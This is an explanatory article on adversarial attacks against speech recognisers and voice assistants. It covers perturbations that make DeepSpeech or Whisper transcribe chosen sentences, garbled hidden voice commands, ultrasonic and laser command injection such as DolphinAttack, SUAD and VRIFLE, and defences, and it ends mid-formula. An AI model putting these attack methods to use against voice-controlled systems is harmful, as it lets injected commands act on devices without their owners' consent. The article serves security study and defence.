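# Adversarial examples against speech recognition and audio classifiers

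## How speech and audio systems work, and what an attacker can change

An audio adversarial example is a sound built or altered to make a machine give an output no human listener would give. The machine may be an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system that turns recorded speech into text, a classifier that labels sounds, a system that checks whose voice is in a recording, or a language model that accepts audio. The attacker usually starts with an ordinary recording of speech or music, called the host recording, and adds a much quieter signal, called the perturbation and written δ.

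The standard example comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). The paper's web page offers two clips in which a listener hears a voice say "without the dataset the article is useless". Mozilla's version of the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribes one clip correctly and the other as "okay google, browse to evil.com". The page calls the difference between the clips subtle, and it is audible on close listening. But a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text*, pointed out that nobody would transcribe what they heard as the second sentence. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, later tried to make Whisper, a much larger recogniser from OpenAI, produce the same sentence. Every size of the model did so for at least half of the recordings they tried.

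### From sound to text

Most modern devices use a capacitive microphone, according to *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled systems (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Sound moves a thin plate in the microphone, the movement changes an electrical capacitance, and a circuit turns that change into a voltage. A converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a whole number. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 of these samples a second and store each in 16 bits, which allows values from −32,768 to 32,767. Sampling can capture frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, here 8,000 hertz. A three-second command becomes a list of 48,000 numbers, and an attacker who controls the file can add δ, another list of 48,000 numbers, to it.

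Most recognisers do not pass these numbers straight to a neural network. Software first picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters away frequencies it does not need. It then cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long according to Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey that gave the field its first common vocabulary for attackers. At 16,000 samples a second such a frame holds N = 320 samples. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the frame as a mixture of frequencies:

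X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1.

The magnitude of X_k gives the strength of the k-th frequency, and the frequencies are 50 hertz apart. The angle of X_k gives the phase, which is where in its cycle that frequency starts. Speech systems normally keep the magnitude and discard the phase, because listeners are less sensitive to phase.

Next come the mel filters, which add up the energy in bands that imitate the ear's resolution. The mel scale maps a frequency f in hertz to

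m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700).

The range from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while the range from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz covers about 24, so the filters separate low frequencies more finely than high ones. The system then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, since perceived loudness grows far more slowly than energy. Older systems applied one more transform to produce mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). In their survey *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that plain filter-bank energies have been replacing MFCCs, because neural networks work well with the overlapping information that the extra transform removes.

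All of this loses information, which matters for security because many different waveforms lead to the same or nearly the same features, and a person may find one of them clear and another unintelligible. Even the first machine that recognised speech, described by Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*, responded to a feature rather than a word. It was a 1920s toy dog called Radio Rex, which sprang into motion at acoustic energy around 500 hertz. Any other sound with enough energy around that frequency should have triggered it as well as the dog's name did.

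In DeepSpeech, the neural network takes the features and returns a probability for each of 28 symbols in every frame: the letters, the space and a special blank. A decoder turns these probabilities into text by choosing one symbol per frame, merging repeats and deleting blanks, so that "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". One second of audio has 50 frames, which allows 28⁵⁰ (roughly 10⁷²) sequences of symbols, too many for any decoder to try. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Beam search keeps several candidate sequences and picks the best at the end, often with help from a language model that estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Whisper instead has an encoder that turns the speech into internal representations and a decoder that produces text one piece at a time, but it also keeps several candidates, five in the tests by Olivier and Raj.

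A classifier gives one score to each label on a fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score, so it needs no decoder. A speaker verifier computes a speaker embedding, a vector that represents who is speaking, and accepts the speaker if that vector is close enough to the one stored for the claimed identity.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An untargeted attack only has to cause an error, while a targeted attack has to produce an output the attacker chose. Abdullah and colleagues use a recording of the word "lock" as their example. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system transcribes the recording as anything else. For a targeted attack, "open" is a harder target than "clock", which sounds almost the same as "lock".

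The value of an untargeted attack, which aims only to cause transcription errors, depends on how the transcript is used. Carlini and Wagner thought such attacks on recognisers had little value, because an attacker gains little by making a system write "sentense" for "sentence". Olivier and Raj give a good counterexample. If a platform transcribes uploads to find hateful speech, a garbled transcript is enough to get a recording past the filter. A voice assistant that receives gibberish will probably do nothing.

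Attacks are divided mainly into white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only some of the model's outputs or none. Abdullah and colleagues split a system into its task, preprocessing, feature extraction, network and decoder, and call an attacker who knows only some of these "grey-box". Their "no-box" attacker knows none of them and never sees an output, like a caller who suspects that a surveillance system is transcribing the line. Attacks also depend on whether the system returns probabilities or only its final text, and on how many queries the attacker can make before they cost too much or make the defender suspicious. In work on images, attackers without access to the target model often build an example on their own model and expect it to fool the target too. This transfer has been much less dependable in audio,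 and Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, still list poor transfer as a weakness of existing attacks.

Attacks also differ in how the audio reaches the model. In an over-the-line attack, the audio file goes directly into the model unchanged. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone records it. A telephone line falls somewhere between the two, since it compresses the audio, loses packets and introduces uneven timing. Even MP3 compression can destroy a delicate perturbation. Carlini and Wagner could make theirs survive it, but only by allowing about 15 decibels more distortion. Of the 18 attacks that Abdullah and colleagues tabulated in 2020, only one had worked over a telephone network, and it was untargeted.

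That taxonomy covers attacks on a finished model. In 2020, its makers knew of no published attack on speech systems that tampered with training data or extracted private information from a model. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), by contrast, includes data poisoning, deepfake voices and attacks on the detectors meant to catch fake voices, as well as adversarial examples. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is broader still, because it covers language models that listen, remember, call software tools and operate devices. Its taxonomy has six areas, starting with sensing the sound and including the source and authority of an instruction, the system's memory and its actions.

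For Wang and colleagues, a system fails when it permits an operation that it would have refused had it identified the speaker and the intended listener. An attack can therefore succeed even when the transcript is entirely correct, as when a system carries out a command spoken on television.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways audio enters a language model. A separate recogniser can transcribe the audio for the model to read, an adaptor can pass the continuous output of an audio encoder to the model, or the system can convert sound into discrete units that the model processes much as it processes words. Only the first necessarily produces a transcript that a defender could inspect before the model acts on it.

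### The basic measures

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a reference text. Count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divide by the number of words N in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

In the opening case, the spoken sentence has seven words, and so does the false transcript, counting "evil dot com" as three. All seven differ, so the WER is 7/7, or 100%. If the false transcript had ten words and none matched, there would be seven substitutions and three insertions, and the WER would be 10/7, or 143%. In practice, Olivier and Raj raised the WER of one small Whisper model to 115%. For targeted attacks, some papers, such as *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), compute the WER against the attacker's sentence instead of the spoken one, so a low WER means the attack worked.

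A success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, so it depends on how success is defined. Carlini and Wagner count a success only if the output matches the target character for character. Olivier and Raj require both an exact match and a quiet perturbation. They succeeded on 16 of 17 recordings (94.1%) against the smallest English-only Whisper model. With so few recordings, one more failure would have lowered the rate by about six percentage points.

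Decibels express ratios on a logarithmic scale. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) sets the power of the host recording x against the power of the perturbation:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_x / P_δ).

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so if the host's typical amplitude is 2,000 and the perturbation's is 20, the power ratio is 10,000 and the SNR is 40 dB. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Olivier and Raj found that random hiss with as much power as the speech (0 dB) gave the largest Whisper model a WER of 32.6%, while an untargeted perturbation at 40 dB, with one ten-thousandth of the speech's power, gave it 34.1%.

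Some figures in decibels measure something other than SNR. Carlini and Wagner compare the peak amplitude of the perturbation with that of the recording and report the result as a negative number. At their mean of −31 dB, the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. Chen and colleagues list the same attack under SNR, at −15 to −45 dB, in a table that gives positive values for other attacks. If the negative values were true SNRs, the perturbation would be far louder than the speech.

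Olivier and Raj say that a targeted attack counts as successful only above 30 dB, yet they report an average of 26.6 dB for their successful attacks on the largest model. Comparisons between papers are unreliable when they depend on a difference of a few decibels.

### Where audio departs from images

Research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers. Some differences between sound and images make audio systems harder to attack, a few make them easier, and several do both.

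The hand-designed front end both helps and hinders an attacker. Image classifiers almost always work on raw pixels, but a speech recogniser first puts audio through fixed processing steps. An attacker can exploit these steps independently of the network, and because many systems share them, one trick can work on many systems. Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks of this kind needed fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds of work. The same steps hinder an attacker who follows gradients, the calculated directions in which a small change to the input brings the output closer to the target. On images, it is often enough to compute the gradient once and move every pixel one small step in the direction it gives. Carlini and Wagner tried this method for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech. It made progress at first but stalled far from the goal, which they attributed to the non-linear front end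 and the many rounds of recurrent processing after it. Recomputing the gradient over thousands of small steps worked every time, so the front end makes the attack take more computation but offers no real protection.

It is harder to judge whether variable length helps or hinders an attacker. A recogniser accepts clips of any duration, and a long host recording gives the attacker more sounds to choose from. Carlini and Wagner found that making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took less distortion than making it write a sentence, so an attacker can silence the unwanted sounds in a long recording and keep those that nearly fit. They saw this advantage of length in their results but could not establish it statistically. Each extra character in the target sentence requires about 0.1 dB more distortion. Chen and colleagues add that audio has too many numbers in it, and contrast 8,000 samples for a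 second of speech with the 784 pixels of an early digit classifier. The comparison is unfair because a common input for a photograph classifier is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, which is more than nine seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second.

Each part of an utterance also depends on what came before, which makes targeted attacks harder. A recurrent network carries memory from frame to frame, so the attacker has to trace the effect of each change through all the later steps, and the gradient can vanish or explode along the way. The same dependence helps an attacker who only wants to cause errors, because one early mistake spoils everything after it. Multilingual Whisper models, for example, first predict the language and then transcribe in that language. Olivier and Raj attacked only the language prediction, at an SNR of 45 dB, and the WER for Armenian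 and Lithuanian rose above 100%.

An attacker can try to make a speech recogniser output practically any sentence that fits into the clip, whereas an image classifier with a thousand labels has only a thousand possible targets. Carlini and Wagner reached DeepSpeech's ceiling of 50 characters per second of audio, though at that density the mean distortion rose to −18 dB. A targeted attack must get every character right, and some characters are much harder to force than others. An untargeted attack avoids this difficulty because nearly all possible outputs are wrong.

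The decoder's search mostly makes attacks harder. Choosing among candidate sequences is not smooth, so it supplies no gradient, and the attacker has to optimise the network's probabilities and hope that the decoder then outputs the target sentence. When Carlini and Wagner refined their method, they reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, but the quieter examples were guaranteed to work only with a greedy decoder. Beam search often produced a sentence close to the target but not identical. End-to-end models, which fold the separate stages into one network, seem more exposed to gradient attacks, although Xu and colleagues argue that they are safer because they have fewer parts to attack. Carlini and Wagner could attack DeepSpeech, an end-to-end model, because they could differentiate through all of it, from the waveform to the loss.

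Sound played in a room changes before a device records it. It weakens with distance and mixes with echoes and background noise, and the loudspeaker and microphone both distort it. Physical attacks on images also have to cope with distance, angle and lighting, but Chen and colleagues judge the transmission loss for images to be small enough to ignore. In audio, the loss was enough to defeat the 2018 examples, none of which worked after being played aloud. The physical setting does help the attacker in one way, because a microphone doesn't have to be pointed at a source to record it, so a device listening to a shared room picks up the attacker's audio along with other sounds.

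The last difference is human hearing, which makes the results harder to judge than the other differences do. Image researchers mostly measure a perturbation with a norm, such as the largest change to any pixel. For a waveform, a norm is a rather poor measure of what people notice. Abdullah and colleagues point out that a sound can be jarring and still have a small norm. An attacker can use a loud sound to mask a quieter perturbation close to it in frequency, but the same perturbation may stand out in a pause. SNR has a similar weakness. *SirenAttack* (2019) cites a recording-industry rule that noise goes unnoticed only if the SNR is at least 20 dB, but accepts examples below that level. Louder perturbations are easier to notice, as a small listening test in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) confirmed. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial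 Examples* (2023) also found that listeners' ratings of noise-like perturbations rose steadily as the noise became quieter. According to *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), it was still unknown how closely the usual measures follow hearing in general.

The remaining option is to ask people, and the results depend on the question. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners judged whether clips sounded clean. They judged 82% of the untouched recordings clean, compared with 14% of those with an ordinary perturbation and 36% of those whose perturbation was hidden using a model of hearing. Although the listeners usually noticed that something was wrong with the altered clips, they wrote down the original sentence when asked what they heard, and in the vast majority of cases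 they heard none of the attacker's words.

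## Commands people cannot understand or cannot hear

The attack on DeepSpeech described above adds a perturbation to an ordinary recording, which the network then transcribes incorrectly. An attacker can also create a new sound that targets the stages that process audio before the network. Some of these sounds are harsh, noisy commands that people can hear but not understand, while others use ultrasound, which people cannot hear. In both cases, the signal that reaches the network closely resembles a spoken command and the network transcribes it correctly, so training a better network does little to stop the attack.

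### Different sounds with nearly the same features

An attacker is free to change whatever a recogniser's front end discards. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), showed that this freedom was enough to give a phone commands that its owner would struggle to understand. (The title is a phrase that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google".)

The researchers' program computed the MFCCs of a spoken command and then ran the computation backwards to get a waveform, filling in the missing detail with noise. The result kept the features a recogniser uses but lost much of what people rely on to follow speech. The researchers varied settings such as the frame length and the number of frequency bands, then tested the results on Google's recognition service to find versions that it still transcribed but people found hard to follow. They didn't need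 to know anything about the network behind the service except that it probably used features of this kind.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, found simpler ways to do the same thing. The most effective was to cut a recording into very short stretches and reverse each one. If a frame has the Fourier transform X_k, the reversed frame has the transform

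X′_k = e^(2πik/N) · X̄_k,

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. Only the phase changes, and the front end ignores it. The four samples 3, 1, 0, 0 and their reversal 0, 0, 1, 3, for example, both have the magnitudes 4, √10, 2, √10. A listener hears the jumps between the reversed stretches as noise. The attacker's stretches need not line up with the recogniser's frames, so in practice the features come out similar rather than identical, and when the researchers cut the recording too finely, every system failed to transcribe it.

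The researchers used three other methods to make commands hard for people to understand. The first randomises the phase of each frequency without changing its strength. The second adds loud tones above the range of speech, which distract a listener but which the recogniser filters out. The third speeds up the command to the fastest speed at which the recogniser can still transcribe it.

### How well machines and people understood them

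Vaidya and colleagues placed a Samsung Galaxy S4 about 30 centimetres from a pair of loudspeakers in a quiet room. All the garbled commands they had selected worked, including ones to open a website and send a text message. They also paid people online to transcribe the clips. More than 95% transcribed the normal "OK Google" perfectly. For the garbled version, the median transcript contained as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds. Context helped listeners, and more of them could guess "facebook.com" than the less famous "xkcd.com". These results make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because the researchers had used earlier listeners' answers to pick the clips that people found hardest.

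Several of the same researchers repeated the attack under harder conditions in *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). They put the loudspeakers about three metres from a Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 and played background noise 15 dB below the commands. They ran 40 trials on the phones with each version of each command. The figures for human listeners come from several hundred online transcripts per clip, except for one clip that had 260.

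| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" worked as the attacker would want. The phones recognised the garbled version in 38 trials and the normal version in 36, while most people could not understand the garbled one. "Call 911" failed, because people understood the garbled clip better than the phones did. The researchers had thought it unintelligible and attributed their mistake to priming, since someone who already knows what a clip says is a poor judge of whether others can understand it. The phones also stopped recognising speech from more than 3.5 metres away. In Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017), a reporter and a colleague tried the commands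 on two phones with limited success, and one phone transcribed "What is my current location" as "Frank Ocean".

Carlini and colleagues then built a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of an older type. Sphinx treats each speech sound as a short series of states. How long each state lasts hardly affects Sphinx, but it does affect human listeners. The researchers therefore shortened each sound from about a dozen frames to as few as four, and searched for a waveform that still led Sphinx through the right states. At first the result worked only when fed to Sphinx directly as a file. To make it work over the air, they repeatedly played an attempt through a loudspeaker, recorded it and corrected the error. One command took 32 hours to make. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 playings from half a metre away, but the file was fitted to that loudspeaker.

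Listeners in this test seemed unable to understand the white-box commands. Only one of 377 transcripts matched the command's meaning, compared with 74% of transcripts of normal speech. When the researchers placed a garbled command between two ordinary sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argued that transcription is too demanding a test because people often perceive more than they can report. They made new clips with the same white-box method and asked easier questions in five experiments, each with 100 people and a chance level of 50%. Listeners distinguished the garbled speech from the same clip played backwards 70.6% of the time. They chose the right last word for a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time, and did no worse when they heard the clip only once and saw the options afterwards. They correctly answered arithmetic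 problems posed in garbled speech, such as "six minus two", 64.6% of the time.

These scores are modest. If listeners either understood a sum or guessed, 64.6% correct means that they understood about 29% of the sums. They also knew that the clips might contain hidden English, which a person in a lift would not know. But 29% is well above zero, and an owner who merely recognises a noise as speech might check the phone. These commands are hard to transcribe, but "unintelligible" is too strong a word for them.

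Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test for their 2019 attacks. They argued that an online survey leaves too many factors uncontrolled, including the listeners' age, hearing and equipment, and relied instead on established findings about hearing. They have much better evidence that machines recognise the distorted audio. They attacked ten speech recognisers and two speaker recognition systems, seven of the twelve commercial, and for each system they found a working distorted version of every phrase they tried. Attacks on the commercial systems took fewer than ten queries. They then played clips aloud one foot from a microphone. Six recognisers received four clips each and transcribed 20 of the 24 perfectly, although Kaldi-DNN did so only after the researchers switched to less distorted clips. DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of its clips.

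### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People in the room can still hear a garbled command, but they can't hear one sent as ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kHz. Phones filter out these frequencies, and a recogniser couldn't interpret them anyway, so the attack relies on a flaw in the hardware.

A perfectly linear microphone or amplifier would only make a signal larger or smaller, and no frequency would come out that had not gone in. Real ones are slightly nonlinear. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the output as

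s_out(t) = A · s_in(t) + B · s_in(t)²,

where A is the ordinary gain and B is the gain of the unwanted squared term. The attacker takes a voice signal m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a carrier wave, a steady tone with a frequency f_c above 20 kHz. AM radio does the same with radio waves. The transmitted sound is

s_in(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πf_c t).

Because cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), the squared term becomes

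(B/2)(1 + m(t))² + (B/2)(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πf_c t).

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency. The device's low-pass filter, which blocks high frequencies, removes it along with the original ultrasound. The first part passes through the filter:

(B/2)(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²).

The constant makes no sound. The middle term equals B · m(t), which is the attacker's voice signal, now at audible frequencies inside the device. The last term is distortion.

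If a single 400 Hz tone replaces the voice on a 25,000 Hz carrier wave, so that m(t) = cos(2π · 400t), the air carries frequencies of 24,600, 25,000 and 25,400 Hz. People cannot hear any of them. Squaring produces the sums and differences of these frequencies. The filter removes the sums, which lie near 50,000 Hz. The differences are 400 Hz, which arises twice, and 800 Hz. The device therefore records a 400 Hz tone of amplitude B and an 800 Hz tone of amplitude B/4, neither of which was present in the air.

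The filter fails because it comes after the microphone and amplifier, by which point the voice has already shifted to ordinary frequencies. Engineers knew that amplifiers cause this shift, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether microphones do too. They put a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and measured the signal between the microphone and the amplifier. The 2 kHz tone appeared with both common types of microphone.

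Zhang and colleagues found that speech also worked. They tested seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, on 16 device models, and every attack they tried succeeded on at least one system. They made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi. Siri was harder to attack because it accepted "Hey Siri" only in its owner's voice, but once activated, it accepted commands in any voice. The attacker did not have to touch the device but had to know its characteristics. They assumed an attacker could learn these by studying the same model beforehand.

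### Longer range and other routes

*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 1.75 metres for DolphinAttack and 3.5 metres for a similar attack called BackDoor. It reports 7.62 metres for LipRead, which achieves this range by splitting the command's spectrum across an array of loudspeakers. All three attacks need a clear path through the air. When Liu and colleagues put objects on a table between the transmitter and a phone 50 centimetres away, DolphinAttack became less successful as the objects got bigger.

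SurfingAttack avoids this problem by sending the ultrasound through the table. A small vibrating element on the underside shakes the tabletop, and a phone lying on top picks up the vibrations. But solids spread a signal out in time. In the approximation that Liu and colleagues use, the speed of a wave in a plate is proportional to the square root of its frequency. The 25,400 Hz component in the example above would then travel about 1.6% faster than the 24,600 Hz one, so the command would smear more the further it travelled.

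SUAD, Liu and colleagues' own attack, corrects for this. An array of microphones locates the phone from the sound of the victim putting it down. A speech generator then produces the command in a copy of the victim's voice, made from about five seconds of recorded speech, and distorts it in advance so that passing through the table roughly undoes the distortion. The researchers tried it on six phones, from the Galaxy S6 and Pixel 3 to the newer Galaxy S24 and Huawei Mate X6. The median rate of waking the assistant was above 89.8%, against at most 74% for SurfingAttack. The median success rate for whole commands such as "turn on camera" was above 82.8%.

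The correction made no difference up to 55 centimetres, because both attacks always succeeded at that range, but it helped a lot further away. Half the commands still worked at between 113 and 158 centimetres for SUAD, depending on the table material, and at between 45 and 110 centimetres for SurfingAttack. Even with a strong signal, SUAD's success rate fell from 84% through a 10-millimetre wooden board to about 33% through a 20-millimetre one. Liu and colleagues also trained their generator on the same table materials used in the tests, so the attack may do worse on an unfamiliar table. Even so, the result shows that phones sold in 2024 still have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues described in 2017.

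These attacks need special transmitters, but the Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT) uses ordinary loudspeakers, which can produce frequencies somewhat above what most adults hear. The sound can come from a video or a call, and the loudspeaker may belong to the device under attack. In *Acoustic Cybersecurity*, McKee and Noever (2023) used frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz against phones, laptops and two generations of Amazon's Echo Dot. They made an Echo Dot respond to a command hidden in a YouTube video and sent other commands through Zoom and Microsoft Teams. They reported a success rate of about 60%. Their longest range, over 100 feet, required specialised hardware. The US vulnerability database lists the weakness as CVE-2023-33248, with a severity score of 7.6 out of 10.

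Some people can hear part of this range. Zhang and colleagues had avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it, and 16 kHz is lower still. An attacker who uses ordinary loudspeakers does not have to bring any equipment but gives up some secrecy.

Light Commands uses a laser instead of sound. The beam's brightness follows the voice signal, which makes a microphone produce the same electrical signal that speech would. Liu and colleagues give its range as 110 metres, far beyond any of the ultrasonic attacks, but the equipment is expensive and the beam needs a clear line to the microphone. Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), add that the attacker must aim precisely and that the user can see the spot of light.

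### Changing a command while the user speaks

All of these attacks work best when nobody is paying attention. When an assistant wakes up by itself, it lights up or answers aloud, and a user who notices can cancel the command. Li and colleagues therefore wanted to attack while the user was already talking to the device, when a response would seem normal.

Ordinary ultrasonic injection fails when someone else is speaking. Li and colleagues sent ten commands by ultrasound to four phones half a metre away and measured the character error rate, which works like WER but counts characters. The error rate averaged 10.8% when the commands were sent alone. When someone else's speech played at the same time, the two voices garbled each other and the rate rose to 96%, even with the ultrasound turned up.

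The VRIFLE attack uses ultrasound to send an adversarial perturbation rather than a spoken command. Inside the microphone, the ultrasound becomes an audible-frequency signal that mixes with the user's speech, and the recogniser transcribes the mixture as the attacker's sentence. A perturbation played through an ordinary loudspeaker has to be quiet or short so that the user doesn't notice it. Users can't hear ultrasound, so VRIFLE's perturbation can be as strong and as long as the hardware allows.

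The attacker does not know what the user will say or when. Li and colleagues therefore optimised each perturbation over many speech clips with random timing, loudness and echo, using a model of how ultrasound distorts a signal in the air and the microphone. They also made a perturbation that silences speech, for users who keep talking after the attacker's sentence ends. One silencing perturbation muted 27,531 utterances not used to make it, and one targeted perturbation changed 18,956. The attack worked from up to 10 metres.

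An attacker using VRIFLE can also hide the attack by recording the user's real command and then injecting it by ordinary ultrasound. The user gets the expected result and has less reason to be suspicious.

VRIFLE requires more knowledge than DolphinAttack. The attacker needs white-box access to the recogniser, a recording device like the victim's to measure beforehand, and an unobstructed path to the target. Hardware differences complicate the attack, since the best carrier frequency varied by 3 kHz among the four phones. A command sent by plain ultrasound needs no access to the recogniser, because any system that understands speech will understand the command once the microphone has recovered the speech from the ultrasound. The same should hold for assistants built on language models that take audio input.

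### Defences

The obvious remedy for ultrasound is a better filter, and Abdullah and colleagues thought this would deal with DolphinAttack easily. The filter must come before the amplifier, so filtering the digital recording in software is too late. *MetaGuardian* (2025) agrees that filtering before the amplifier would help, but notes that modifying commercial microphones and fitting external filters are both difficult in practice. It instead proposes acoustic metamaterials, which are structures whose shape controls how sound passes through them. Attackers can use such structures too, and *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) does so to make the transmitting equipment easier to carry.

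Software can instead look for traces of the attack in the recording. One is the squared voice term m(t)², which produced the 800 Hz tone in the earlier example. Speech that arrives normally has no such component of comparable strength. The carrier can also leave a straight line across the spectrum at one frequency. Zhang and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could tell recovered commands from real speech. Liu and colleagues object that a warning often comes after the device has carried out the command, and that switching off the microphone in response also blocks the user's own commands.

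They prefer jamming, in which the phone's own loudspeaker constantly plays a quiet perturbation on an 18 kHz carrier. If an attack arrives on a 25 kHz carrier, the microphone's nonlinearity mixes the two signals and shifts the perturbation to around 7 kHz, the difference between the carriers, where it interferes with the attacker's command. Without an attack, there is no second carrier to mix with, so very little of the perturbation reaches the recogniser. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts by SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack from 50 centimetres and did not stop users from waking their assistants. These attacks were tested as originally designed, and an attacker who knows about the jamming might do better. A phone that plays an 18 kHz signal all day may also annoy children, for the reason Zhang and colleagues gave.

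To defend against noise-like commands, Carlini and colleagues tried degrading the audio slightly, reasoning that a garbled command is already close to the limit of what a recogniser can transcribe. Randomly discarding 8% of the samples cut the share of garbled sentences that Google transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by about one percentage point. Discarding 20% cut the share to 7.5% but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14 points. A classifier did better, catching 99.8% of the garbled commands and wrongly rejecting 0.2% of normal ones. However, its training data contained garbled commands of the same kind, and it caught only 69% of the white-box commands, a kind not included in that data. Abdullah and colleagues ran a voice activity detector, which separates speech from noise, on 36 of their clips. It detected speech in every one, so it would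 not have blocked any of them.

Checking who is speaking has become less useful over time. It keeps out strangers' voices, but not an attacker who has a short recording of the owner. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues cited a system that needed ten minutes of speech to imitate a voice, whereas SUAD needs about five seconds. Abdullah and colleagues distorted real recordings of the legitimate speakers instead of imitating them, and two of Microsoft's speaker recognition services still identified the voices correctly.

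A device can also tell the user that it has received a command, or ask for confirmation. A beep is easy to add, and Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker would find it nearly impossible to cancel one with an opposing sound wave. But an attacker can still drown it out with noise, as Vaidya and colleagues suggested, and people get used to beeps. If the device asks for a spoken "yes", the attacker can inject that too. Carlini and colleagues considered making the user solve an audio CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted speech meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, but Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of the puzzles from Google's own service, and recognisers have improved much since. Confirming on the screen would stop any attack that works by sound alone, but it takes away much of the convenience of a voice assistant. It therefore makes most sense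 for commands that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as sending money or unlocking a door.

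## Changing a recording so that a recogniser writes a chosen sentence

Making a network mistranscribe someone else's speech as a chosen sentence is harder than making it correctly transcribe a garbled or ultrasonic command, which already contains the attacker's words. The standard method needs white-box access, because the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate how each sample of the recording affects the transcript. The attacker then adjusts the samples until the transcript is the chosen sentence.

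### Houdini and its near misses

*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) presented the first successful attack on a deep speech recogniser, a network similar to DeepSpeech 2. It addressed the problem that an attacker wants to raise the WER, but the WER has no useful gradient. Because the WER counts whole words, a tiny change to the audio usually leaves it unchanged, and it jumps when a word in the transcript changes. An attacker can instead follow the gradient of the smooth loss used to train the network, but a change that increases this loss a lot may increase the WER only a little.

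The Houdini loss combines the two:

P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] · WER(ŷ, y).

Here g is the network's score for a sentence given the audio x, y is the correct sentence, ŷ is the sentence the network currently scores highest, and γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The first factor changes smoothly with the audio, so it has a gradient, and the second gives more weight to worse errors. In a targeted attack, y is the attacker's chosen sentence, and the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it.

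Houdini worked well for causing errors of any kind. At the smallest perturbation size that Cisse and colleagues tried, it caused 2.3 times the WER that the ordinary training loss did. Targeted attacks were much less successful. When the target sounded unlike the original speech, the output was wrong but often nothing like the target. When the two sounded alike, the output became more like the target but didn't necessarily match it. In one example, the speaker says "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target is "a green thank saint frenzier". The network produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which has three errors against a five-word target, or a WER of 60%. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognisers than on the two kinds of vision system they had also attacked.

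### How a recogniser scores a whole sentence

Carlini and Wagner overcame this difficulty within a year. Their attack uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the loss used to train DeepSpeech. Training data for speech usually consists of recordings and their transcripts, and as Hannun explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017), nobody knows how the characters line up with the audio. CTC gets around this by considering every possible alignment.

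An alignment π gives each frame one symbol, which can be a blank, written ε. To turn the alignment into text, the decoder merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b ε ε b" becomes "a b b". If the two blank frames contained b instead, all the b's would merge into one, so the recogniser can write a double letter only if there is a blank between the two letters.

If q_i(s) is the probability that the network gives symbol s in frame i, the probability of an alignment is the product over all frames:

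Pr(π | x) = ∏ q_i(π_i).

The probability of a sentence p is the sum over every alignment that collapses to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

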